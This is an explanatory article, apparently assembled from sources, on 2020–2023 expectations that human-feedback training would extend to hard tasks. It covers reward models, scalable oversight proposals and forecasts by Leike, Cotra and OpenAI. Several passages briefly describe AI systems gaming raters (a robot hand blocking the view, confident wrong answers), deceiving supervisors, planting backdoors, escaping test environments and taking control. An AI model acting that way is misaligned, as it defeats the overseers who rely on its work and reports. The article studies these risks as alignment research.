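# Expectations in 2020–2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback would extend to hard tasks

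## How training on human preferences works, and what counts as a hard task

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, using video games and simulated robots. A language model on its own only continues the text it receives, and by 2023 RLHF was the main way laboratories turned one into an assistant that follows instructions. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from March 2022, was a prominent early example.

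The tasks in that early work were mostly ones that an ordinary careful reader can judge. Nearly half the requests in InstructGPT's comparison data asked for a piece of writing, such as a short story, and most of the rest were questions, brainstorming, chat and rewriting. RLHF made models better at such tasks. Between 2020 and 2023, many people at AI laboratories and in AI alignment (research on making AI systems do what their developers intend) expected that, with AI systems helping the human judges, it would also work on tasks that take an expert to judge, and eventually on research. The period for testing that expectation ends in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1 model began a phase of training mainly on answers that a program can check.

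### From base model to assistant

Training starts from a base model, a network that has learned only to predict the next fragment of text in a huge body of writing. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (the InstructGPT paper), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's base model GPT-3 in a sequence of steps that later work largely kept.

First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yielded 36 pairwise comparisons.

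Those pairs train the reward model, which scores answers in place of the raters. It begins as a copy of a network already trained on the demonstrations, but its last layer outputs a single score instead of text. In the final step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person grades these answers, which keeps the method affordable but also means that the results depend on what the reward model has learned from the raters.

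The reward model rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y_1)}}{e^{\,r(x,y_1)} + e^{\,r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, which depends only on the gap between their scores. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. Solving for the gap gives $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, the logarithm of the odds, where $P$ is the probability on the left. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

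Reinforcement learning then searches for the language model $\pi$ that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts. $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the starting model, which has learned from demonstrations and now stays fixed. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ and answers drawn from $\pi$. The term after the minus sign is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. On average it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

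Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and because without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), aims for the same optimum but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The term "preference training" covers both DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

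### When the raters are wrong

Rafailov and colleagues also write out the best possible solution to that objective. For any two answers, training multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the first rather than the second by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the first answer's reward minus the second's. This makes it easy to trace how the raters' accuracy affects the finished model.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one better than the other, and the starting model gives each of them half the time.

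| How often raters pick the better answer | Learned reward gap | How often the trained model gives the better answer, β = 1 | The same, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 | 90% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4 | 60% | 98% |
| 40% | ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.4 | 40% | 2% |

When the penalty weight β is 1, the finished model reproduces the raters' split between two answers. A smaller β exaggerates the split, which helps if the raters pick the better answer more than half the time. Raters who pick it only 60% of the time can produce a model that gives it 98% of the time. If they pick it only 40% of the time, they find the worse answer more persuasive, so it gets the higher reward and training pushes the model towards it. The change happens at 50% because, under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer preferred more than half the time always has the higher reward, as *Conditional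 Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) explains.

Hiring more raters of the same kind does not help, because extra comparisons only make the 40% estimate more precise. Correcting for carelessness does not help either. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which seems sensible for people comparing clips a second or two long. But random answers move a rate towards 50%, not past it, so a rate that stays below 50% suggests a mistake that the raters share.

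Such a mistake is hard to spot from the ratings alone. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer, and raters erred independently and at the same rate, that figure would fit raters who are right about 84% of the time and raters who are right about 16% of the time equally well. On stories and summaries the higher number is surely more plausible, but only because of what we know about the task.

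*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out that the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of a preference, not how strong the preference is. If 90% of raters prefer one answer for its tidier layout, the learned gap in reward between the two answers is about 2.2. The gap is the same if 90% prefer a correct diagnosis to a dangerous one.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a worse answer can win because the reward model learns from human approval, so training can exploit any difference between what is good and what people rate highly. They describe a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object while raters watched on a flat image. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object instead of towards it, because the raters could not tell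 the difference from that angle. A language model that sounds confident when it is wrong is rewarded in much the same way.

The table simplifies by treating one pair of answers in isolation. A reward model learns from many thousands of pairs, so it could in principle learn what makes an answer correct from easy cases, where raters are reliable, and apply that to hard cases, where they are not. Whether it does so has to be tested by experiment.

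### Who can judge the answer

So a good deal turns on which tasks leave raters at 90% and which leave them at 40%. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by what a person can do with them. Some behaviour a person can demonstrate. Some a person can only recognise, and some a person can recognise only after someone has pointed out the flaws. Beyond that lie cases where the alleged flaws themselves need checking. For the forecasts of 2020–2023 a slightly different grading is more convenient, by who can tell a good answer from a bad one:

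- Any careful person. A summary of a short post belongs here, and so does a simulated robot's backflip. Raters need attention and clear instructions.
- A person with AI help. Someone may miss a bug in a long program and still recognise it once a tool points to the line.
- Only an expert, as with a long answer to a physics question, or a translation that a person who speaks one of the two languages cannot check. Laboratories can pay experts to rate, so RLHF can still work here, at a higher price per comparison.
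- Nobody yet. An example is which of two research programmes will pay off, or what a new gene will eventually do to an ecosystem. Experts may disagree about such things, or they may agree and be wrong: nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a medium for light waves, the luminiferous aether, that does not exist.

A task's grade can change over time. Much of the optimism about AI help amounted to a belief that it would move tasks from the last two grades into the second.

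Whether people find a result hard to judge is separate from whether a program can check it. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the term "fuzzy tasks" for tasks, such as giving health advice, that have no adequate automatic training signal. Cotra contrasted these with the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good, but nobody needs to recognise them, because the rules determine who won. This kind of training signal is called a verifiable reward. It comes from an automatic check, such as a game result, a passed software test, or a matching answer to a mathematics problem, so it can be available even for competition problems that are too hard for nearly every rater.

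Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) divide fuzzy tasks further in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, written at the UK's AI Security Institute. They note that deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, since nobody can specify exactly what makes the answer right, but people do it easily. On what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgment is systematically flawed, so approval no longer indicates that an answer is correct. These tasks, in the bottom row of the table, are the real test of the expectation about RLHF. Success on Go or competition mathematics bears on it only indirectly.

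Real work tends to mix the two kinds of task. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if it has clear criteria that experts agree on, and they count writing the code for an experiment as one. Yet a project that looks crisp can involve many judgment calls, such as which behaviour to look for and how to present the results.

### How AI systems might help the judge

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep human judgment reliable on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. The need for it was clear before anyone applied RLHF to a general assistant. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) observed that human judgment fails as a training signal once a task is too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. Three proposals for using AI to help people judge such tasks recur in the forecasts.

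In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques, which are written comments that point out flaws in an answer. They reasoned that critiques would help human raters, who still make the decision, because confirming a flaw is easier than finding one.

In a debate, two AI systems give competing answers and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. In Irving and colleagues' example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The system arguing for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The proposal depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

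*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes recursive reward modeling, in which developers train assistants on tasks that people can judge, use them to help people judge a harder task, and repeat the process. To train a system that writes research papers, for example, developers would first train another to check whether the experiments were done correctly and reported accurately. Leike and colleagues left open whether one assistant's mistakes lead to larger ones in the next.

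This approach assumes that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, but only for "many tasks". They give yes-or-no questions as a counterexample, because a bare "yes" contains nothing that helps the judge check it. They think the assumption holds again if the judge also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

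### Three meanings of "extend"

A forecast that RLHF would extend to hard tasks can refer to several different claims, and evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

The expectation can be a claim about the training signal, namely that raters with suitable help will prefer the better answer more often than the worse one. In the table, such help would raise the 40% row above 50%. An experiment in which critiques help raters catch more errors supports this claim, but it does not show how good a model becomes after training on the improved ratings.

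It can also be a claim about elicitation, meaning that training gets a model to use knowledge or skill it already has. This was Cotra's main interest. GPT-3 had learned a great deal about symptoms and remedies, but when people asked it for health advice, it gave something like what a random internet user would improvise. Rafailov and colleagues describe preference training similarly. They say a coding model should understand common programming mistakes, but its own output should lean towards the good code that is perhaps rare in its training data.

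Another version of the claim is that preference training builds new ability, which it can do in some settings. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human comparisons, with no demonstration to copy. But the robot could make as many attempts as it needed in simulation, and anyone can see whether the attempts are getting closer to a backflip.

The odds formula shows why new ability is the more demanding goal for a language model. Suppose the starting model gives a brilliant answer one time in a million and a mediocre one almost always. For the two to become equally likely, the brilliant answer needs a reward advantage of about 14 times β. The formula allows an advantage that large, but the reward model can score only what the language model writes, and an answer this rare may never appear during training. No reward can raise the probability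 of an answer that the starting model has no chance of producing.

The boundary between eliciting an ability and building one is blurry, since a model may know every step of an argument but never have put the steps together. Repeated rounds of training blur it further. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can collect new comparisons on the improved model's outputs and train again, which gives raters more chances to see good but rare answers. In their project, though, most of the comparisons came from models that had learned only from demonstrations.

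## What laboratories and researchers said they expected, 2020–2023

Although RLHF was adopted rapidly, most of the people closest to it thought that plain RLHF would fail on tasks people cannot judge. They hoped that AI help would widen the range of things people can judge far enough for models to take over alignment research. Some of their statements are forecasts, while others are research goals or assumptions that an author made to see what would follow, so it would be unfair to score them all alike.

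The eleven statements below are also not all independent. Six come from Jan Leike, alone or with colleagues at OpenAI, so some of the agreement among the eleven comes from one researcher repeating his view.

### Proposals and assumptions, 2021–2022

In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed that researchers systematically try to draw out everything models like GPT-3 could do on fuzzy tasks. This was a call for research more than a forecast. Her main precedent was OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts, where training on people's ratings had produced better summaries than the ones Reddit users wrote. She thought the method could plausibly work on much harder tasks, especially if people broke those tasks into parts. She also thought that demonstrations alone would probably not be enough for such tasks and that RLHF would probably be necessary.

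She suggested an experiment, which she called sandwiching, to get beyond what raters could already judge. Researchers first train a model with feedback from experts, for example in physics or programming. Then people without that expertise try to bring a model to the same standard, using AI help and any other aids the researchers can devise. The researchers compare the two models to see how close the non-experts came.

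Cotra came closest to a forecast in an appendix, where she considered models that outperform every human at some fuzzy task, leaving no experts to compare them with. Her starting assumption was that techniques that let novices match experts would have a good chance of continuing to work. If they had worked in several fields and for people of differing ability, she saw no particular reason for them to stop working just as models passed the best humans. She said she was very unsure about this stage, and she acknowledged that models in 2021 might still be too weak to give judges much help.

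A year later, in March 2022, Leike made a claim with more conditions. According to Daniel Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he had worked on RLHF and recursive reward modeling at DeepMind for four years before joining OpenAI in early 2021. OpenAI's plans therefore come quite directly from the programme that DeepMind researchers published in 2018.

Leike wanted to build a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, which would then help to align its more capable successors. He wrote that if people can recognise a good alignment proposal, possibly with help from an AI system they trust, then RLHF and ideas like recursive reward modeling "might suffice" to align such a system, given sufficiently capable models. He asked readers to imagine the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model, or the best of a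 million, which a judge might be able to pick out even if they could never have come up with it. He attached no date or probability, and he said that the AI of the day was nowhere near doing alignment research better than people.

Leike used "suffice" in a narrow sense. He assumed the model would be capable and asked whether developers could get useful and honest research help from it.

Researchers at Anthropic were more cautious about how widely human judgment would be useful. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues wrote that they expected human feedback to have its biggest advantage where people have complex intuitions that they can easily express but can hardly turn into rules. They therefore chose tasks that were as familiar as possible. They thought other techniques might be more efficient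 and effective for honesty, although their models did improve on honesty tests. They were hopeful about methods that don't use human feedback, since many facts have sources other than human judgment.

In one example from Bai and colleagues, someone asked their model about the origin of the word "gaol", and it gave a fluent answer with some small mistakes. They thought most readers would struggle to notice the mistakes without looking the word up. Once errors become that subtle, they wrote, raters no longer penalise them properly, and the model's incentives may drift away from what its developers want. Any dictionary could have settled the question, so the limit they described was already visible in everyday chat, well before tasks as hard as scientific research.

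In July 2022, Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* described a strategy called human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT). A company trains one powerful model to master many difficult tasks at once, such as software development, novel-writing and forecasting, through reinforcement learning on human feedback and other measures of performance. Cotra's "HFDT scales far" assumption was that the same high-level training strategy, applied to larger models and harder tasks, would eventually produce models that can advance frontier science and technology on their own.

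Cotra called the assumption plausible but said she would not defend it. She made it to argue that such training would probably end with AI systems taking control from humanity if companies raced ahead with only the most obvious precautions. Nor was her story of one company training a single "scientist model" what she mainly expected to happen. She expected slower progress, more specialised models, and systems that learn over years of actual use. She thought transformative AI, meaning AI that sets off an explosion in research and development, was plausible within 15 to 30 years, with a chance of more than 5% that it would come within ten. She also said HFDT might not work at all, because the necessary model might cost too much, developers might fail to produce enough hard and varied tasks, or the optimisation might run into trouble.

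Cotra also wrote in the post that she knew of a growing number of executives and researchers at AI companies who thought something of this kind could work soon. From informal conversations, she had the impression that many machine-learning researchers would bet on it. She did not name any of them, so nobody can check how firmly they held the view or exactly what they had in mind.

Cotra defined HFDT broadly, which matters for any attempt to test it. She expected developers to combine human feedback with automated signals, such as whether a program compiles. On some tasks, such as playing a game, the human evaluators might defer to the automatic score entirely. She compared them to a boss whose opinion of an employee depends heavily on sales figures. But she excluded training on automated rewards alone. She also excluded advanced versions of debate and recursive reward modeling, because nobody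 had yet used them to train a leading model and there was no strong evidence that they would let human supervision keep up with AI.

### OpenAI's first plan

In August 2022 Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu published OpenAI's alignment plan, *Our approach to alignment research*. It has three parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to assist human evaluation, and training them to do alignment research. OpenAI did not expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but regarded RLHF as a building block for the other methods.

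The plan's forecast concerns a nearer target, systems aligned well enough to advance alignment research substantially. OpenAI wrote that it could "likely" build them even without fundamentally new ideas about alignment, a firmer claim than Leike's "might suffice" five months earlier. It aimed to hand almost all of the intellectual work to AI systems, so that human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing what those systems produced. OpenAI did not know when its models would be capable enough to contribute.

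The plan ends with a list of limitations that qualify this confidence. An AI assistant might amplify its own subtle biases through the people it helps. The hardest parts of alignment might be unrelated to the training signal. And the least capable model useful for alignment research might already be too dangerous unless it was properly aligned. OpenAI conceded that its own systems would then be of little help.

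Others assumed that RLHF would extend to hard tasks in order to make an argument concrete. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, first circulated in 2022, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) assume that developers create AGI by applying RLHF to a large base model on a wide range of computer-based tasks. Their scenario relies more purely on human feedback than Cotra's, which also allows feedback from game scores and compilers. In the published version, they describe the setup as combining elements of the training used for ChatGPT, Sparrow (a dialogue agent that DeepMind trained on human judgments) and other systems. They assume that better architectures, larger scale and better training tasks will produce a system far more capable than these.

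They do not argue that this will happen, and they expect a similar analysis to apply to several other training methods. So we can infer little from the paper about whether they thought RLHF would lead to AGI. It does suggest that RLHF seemed like the natural method to assume to specialists at the time.

### A deadline and some numbers, 2023

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a workshop talk in February 2023, Leike (2023) said he expected RLHF to start failing at around the point where AI can do harder tasks than people can reliably evaluate. He drew a graph of task difficulty against AI progress, in which the difficulty of the tasks AI can do rises as AI improves, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not.

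Past that point, Leike pictured recursive reward modeling in levels, with ordinary RLHF as level one and each later level relying on assistants from the level below. He thought level two, where he placed writing a large codebase, would get people very far.

Leike said that people would quite soon have to rely on assistants whose work they could not check directly, and that he did not know how they would tell which level a given task was on. A model might become better at telling this than its supervisors, and disregard their wishes whenever a task was beyond them. He had opened the talk by saying that he would not present solutions, and he described the methods as ideas that nobody yet knew would work. He forecast fairly firmly that plain RLHF would fail, and expressed a hope about what might replace it.

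Anthropic's main public statement, *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), opens with the belief that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps starting within a decade, and that this might not go well. The company's list of research focuses, as quoted in *What is Anthropic's alignment research agenda?*, begins with "scaling supervision". The list shows that this was a research goal, but not how likely it was to succeed.

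On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. OpenAI dedicated 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort. It planned first to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that does alignment research about as well as human researchers, and then to run it on a vast scale. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and said that success was not guaranteed, but that it was optimistic. It would count the problem as solved only if it could also convince the machine-learning and safety communities that it was solved.

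OpenAI sounded less confident than it had the previous August, when it expected to make substantial progress without fundamentally new ideas. It now wrote that its current techniques, including RLHF, would not scale to superintelligence and that it needed scientific and technical breakthroughs. The two statements are compatible, because the earlier one was about systems good enough to help with research and the later one was about systems far more capable than their supervisors.

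Still, the plan had grown, and AI-assisted evaluation was now one method among several. OpenAI also wanted to understand how models generalise from tasks that people can supervise to tasks that they cannot, to search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the model, and to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests would catch them. If the plan succeeded, that would not necessarily mean that human feedback was the reason.

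Leike gave the most exact figures in his conversation with Filan later that month:

- By mid-2025 the team should have a good sense of which techniques could align an automated researcher.
- By mid-2026 that researcher should be mostly done, if models were capable enough by then.
- By mid-2027 the team should have solved the core problem of aligning superintelligence.

Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would succeed in aligning superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year before. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that stood at 15%. Leike replied that the market was about whether OpenAI would manage it in four years, which could be a much harder question. His own estimate had no deadline, so both numbers can be reasonable, but his is very hard to score.

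In the same conversation, Leike divided the work he expected the automated researcher to do into two kinds. The first is ordinary machine-learning work, such as implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. He expected AI to become very good at this regardless of what his team did. The second is answering questions particular to alignment, such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight or what to do next after finishing a paper. This is close to the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Leike said that to multiply research output tenfold or more, one would want to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, which would have to include the second kind.

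His account of how to train a model on such questions is recognisably RLHF. A person judges whether a proposed research direction seems better than anything they would have come up with, and that judgment shapes the reward, so developers need not wait years to learn whether the direction paid off. He was less sure how well this kind of training would compete with reinforcement learning on correct solutions. OpenAI had recently found that feedback on each step of a mathematical solution worked better than feedback on the final answer alone, but he told Filan it was "very unclear" whether such step-by-step training would remain competitive in the long run. He did not mind much if it produced a less capable model, because an automated researcher only has to be useful and trustworthy and does not have to beat rival products.

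In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about two weeks after the announcement, Leike said, "We fundamentally don't think that RLHF will scale", but he thought the team's approach was "pretty likely going to work". He said the team's job was to make sure that people could trust the alignment research produced by systems that are really good at machine-learning research. He corrected the common misreading that the team was trying to train such systems itself. Leike expected them to arrive whether or not OpenAI built them, though he granted that nobody knew if this would happen within a few years.

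Leike's claim was mostly about eliciting ability rather than creating it. He expected larger models to supply the research skill and assisted human judgment to get them to use it honestly. Cotra's HFDT assumption goes further, because in her scenario reinforcement learning on hard tasks also builds much of the skill.

### Six expectations to test

These statements reduce to six claims that evidence could support or undermine. The table gives the closest source for each claim and how strongly its authors put it.

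| | Expectation | Closest statements | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RLHF brings steady gains on tasks people can judge, truthfulness included | Leike, February 2023; Bai and colleagues had doubts about honesty | Forecast, disputed for truthfulness |
| 2 | AI help makes raters reliable on harder tasks | Leike, February 2023 | Hope, with a proposal for testing it |
| 3 | Training on assisted judgments beats training on unaided ones | OpenAI, August 2022 | Research goal |
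| 4 | Human feedback on diverse tasks scales to frontier research with no new training strategy | Cotra, July 2022 | Assumption, "plausible" |
| 5 | These methods yield an automated alignment researcher | OpenAI, August 2022; OpenAI, July 2023 | Forecast ("likely"), then a goal with a date |
| 6 | Plain RLHF starts to fail where people cannot judge | Leike, OpenAI, Bai and colleagues | Firm forecast |

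**1. Gains on tasks people can judge.** Evidence of these gains has to come from outside the training loop, because a rising score from the reward model may only mean that the model has learned to produce what the reward model scores highly. The case for real gains would be stronger if new raters preferred each version to the last and the model's factual statements, checked against references, also became more accurate. Rising approval without better accuracy would count against it. This is most likely to happen with truthfulness, because many questions resemble the one about "gaol", where a rater could find the mistake but usually won't look for it.

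**2. Reliable raters on harder tasks.** In his talk, Leike proposed a test in which researchers take a model's answer to a real request and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They show a judge one of the two at random and see whether the judge finds the flaw, sometimes with AI help and sometimes without. The test does not need an expert to supply the right answer. Someone in the audience pointed out that judges might notice signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself.

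The expectation gains support if people with an assistant's help are right clearly more often on tasks where unaided people do badly, even when an answer is designed to mislead them. Finding more flaws is not enough, since an assistant can also persuade people of flaws that are not there. And if the assistant does just as well on its own, the human judge is reliable only by approving what the assistant concludes.

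**3. Better models from assisted judgments.** More accurate ratings do not necessarily produce a better model. The cleanest test is to train two copies of one model, one on assisted ratings and the other on the same number of unaided ratings, and have people who know the right answers grade both. A clear lead for the copy trained on assisted ratings would support the expectation. It would count against the expectation if the copies did equally well, or if the model had learned to exploit blind spots that the judge and the assistant share. OpenAI's own warning about amplified biases suggests that such exploitation could happen.

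Cotra's assumption that HFDT would scale to frontier research can be read broadly or strictly. A model that advances frontier research on its own might have been trained almost entirely on verifiable rewards. On the broad reading, it still qualifies as HFDT if human feedback played some part, which makes the assumption very hard to refute. But Cotra wrote that she expected human feedback to be especially important, and on the stricter reading, a switch to mostly automatic rewards would count against her assumption.

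On either reading, the claim is only about ability. In Cotra's scenario, the model becomes an excellent scientist and also learns to deceive the people who rate it. So HFDT could scale far even if the sixth expectation, about the failure of plain RLHF, also came true.

**5. An automated alignment researcher.** This expectation would be supported only if researchers handed over nearly all of their tasks, including the choice of what to study, and had good grounds for trusting the results. Human feedback and AI-assisted evaluation would also have to be a large part of what made this possible. A system that ran experiments superbly but had unreliable research judgment would not be enough, since it would fill only the first of Leike's two buckets.

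Leike's dates of mid-2026 and mid-2027 fall after the period under test, which ends in September 2024, and the second has not yet come. He also allowed in advance for a delay if models turned out not to be capable enough. The absence of such a system in 2024 is therefore weak evidence against him. Progress towards his first milestone, a set of techniques that researchers would trust, is a fairer test.

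The forecasters predicted that RLHF would fail on questions people cannot judge. Their prediction is supported if a model becomes more convincing on such questions after RLHF without becoming right more often. The comparison must be with the same model before RLHF, because a newer and larger base model may be right more often for reasons unrelated to the raters. Evidence against the prediction would be a reward model that learns what makes an answer correct from easy comparisons and applies it successfully to hard ones. Leike said only that RLHF would "start" failing, so a gradual loss of accuracy is enough to support his prediction.

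### The verdicts

Each expectation receives one of five verdicts, or two where a broad and a strict reading come apart.

- *Borne out*: by September 2024 the evidence met the standard above, on the kind of task that the expectation is about.
- *Partly*: it held for some of those tasks, or for one half of the claim, and failed or went untested elsewhere.
- *Not in the period*: by September 2024 it had not happened, or the experiments pointed the other way.
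- *Reached by another route*: the result came about, during the period or later, mainly through something other than human feedback and assisted judgment. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards is the obvious candidate.
- *Undecided*: the right experiment is missing, or the results conflict, or several changes happened together and nobody can separate their effects.

No statement is scored "wrong", because hardly any came with a date by which it could fail. The closest fair verdict is "not in the period". A verdict also reflects more on people who made stronger statements. Cotra declined to defend her assumption that HFDT would scale, so it would reflect less on her if that assumption failed. Leike, OpenAI and Anthropic's researchers said with some confidence that plain RLHF would not work well on tasks that nobody can judge, and it would reflect more on them if it did.

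## The arguments for and against the expectation

The case for extending RLHF to hard tasks has four premises: judging work is easier than doing it, AI assistants can point out flaws that people can then confirm, assistants trained on easy judgments help with harder ones, and base models already hold much of the knowledge the work needs. Leike gave the fullest version in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), where he also listed many of the objections.

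### Judging is easier than doing

Leike's most precise evidence comes from computer science. Problems in the class NP are, roughly, those where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved comparably quickly. He saw the same gap between checking and doing in ordinary life. Football crowds can tell who is playing well, buyers can compare phones they could never build, and companies spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working.

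Academic research is closer to what Leike wanted to automate. He estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. But when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on only 77% of decisions to accept or reject, compared with the 62.5% expected if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Reviewers can also all make the same mistake, as raters can. Leike claimed only that it is easier to judge whether a paper will get into NeurIPS than to write one that does.

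He named some exceptions. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether a file contains an encrypted dog. Nutritional supplements are a more ordinary case. Buyers cannot measure what is in a pill without expensive laboratory equipment, so low-quality products often flood the market.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the intuition that checking is easier than generating comes from a biased sample. People get it from thinking about problems in NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. For other problems, checking can be harder. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops. One reply is that a judge seldom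 has to settle every case. Someone who wants a program that stops can reject one they can't understand and ask for another. This works if confusing programs turn up by accident, but much less well if whoever writes them is looking for programs that seem fine but aren't.

Leike accepted that work designed to mislead may be much harder to judge. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a backdoor in another model just by controlling the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who did not know this trick would miss the backdoor. Reviewers may also be unable to run code they suspect is designed to break out of its test environment. In that case, he wrote, it could be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find the hidden flaw.

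Training on approval can cause the same trouble without any malice. A commenter on Cotra's 2021 proposal thought the most likely failure by far was a system that looks good to its supervisors without being good. The commenter expected any project that measured its success entirely by human feedback to fail, and feared that such projects would also produce the most impressive demonstrations. The commenter found sandwiching more promising because it checks the non-experts' results against experts, but put 80% on nobody solving it in a way that carries over between fields without major conceptual progress. People have faced the problem for centuries. A business owner who knows no law and works with a lawyer who does not know what the owner wants usually gets a worse contract than an owner who knows the law.

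Cotra agreed that looking good without being good was a major problem. She was less pessimistic about solving it, since few people had tried and nobody yet knew whether it was easy or very hard.

### Is alignment research easy to judge?

Leike's plan needs the premise to hold for alignment research, though not everywhere. In his February 2023 talk, he argued that if good alignment ideas were no easier to recognise than to invent, anyone who had one would struggle to convince others. Everyone would have to wait until they all had the same idea, which seemed to him rough and weird.

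A participant in the discussion under Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* thought the opposite danger was more likely, because people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. The participant's example was AES, a cipher widely considered secure, which took perhaps a tenth of the effort to design that cryptographers had spent learning which attacks a good cipher must withstand. This seems to me the stronger argument, since Leike's shows that a failure of judgment would be bad for everyone, which is no evidence that judgment works.

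Another participant illustrated the worry by supposing that 2<sup>200</sup> possible short documents are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and that only 2<sup>100</sup> of those are correct. A proposal picked at random from the promising ones would then have one chance in 2<sup>100</sup> of being correct. One reply is that the same count applies to proposals by human authors, who do much better than that because they don't pick at random. Wentworth's side answered that human authors can see how they arrived at a proposal and so can trust the process as well as the result, whereas faking an understandable train of thought might be easier for an AI system than following one.

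In the same discussion, Christiano said that recognising good work is far easier than producing it in mathematics, and often in physics and computer science, but that in some fields everything depends on complicated judgments. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle. Wentworth thought good work was easy to recognise in fields like mathematics because they have precise formulations of their central concepts, which alignment lacks.

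Critics of OpenAI's plan pointed out in 2023 that experts in the field disagreed about which existing work had been useful, including whether RLHF itself had helped. Leike had conceded that there was such disagreement about conceptual work. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) argued, plausibly, that human evaluation has a decent record in empirical sciences, which much alignment research resembles, and a weaker one in philosophy and in forecasting the far future.

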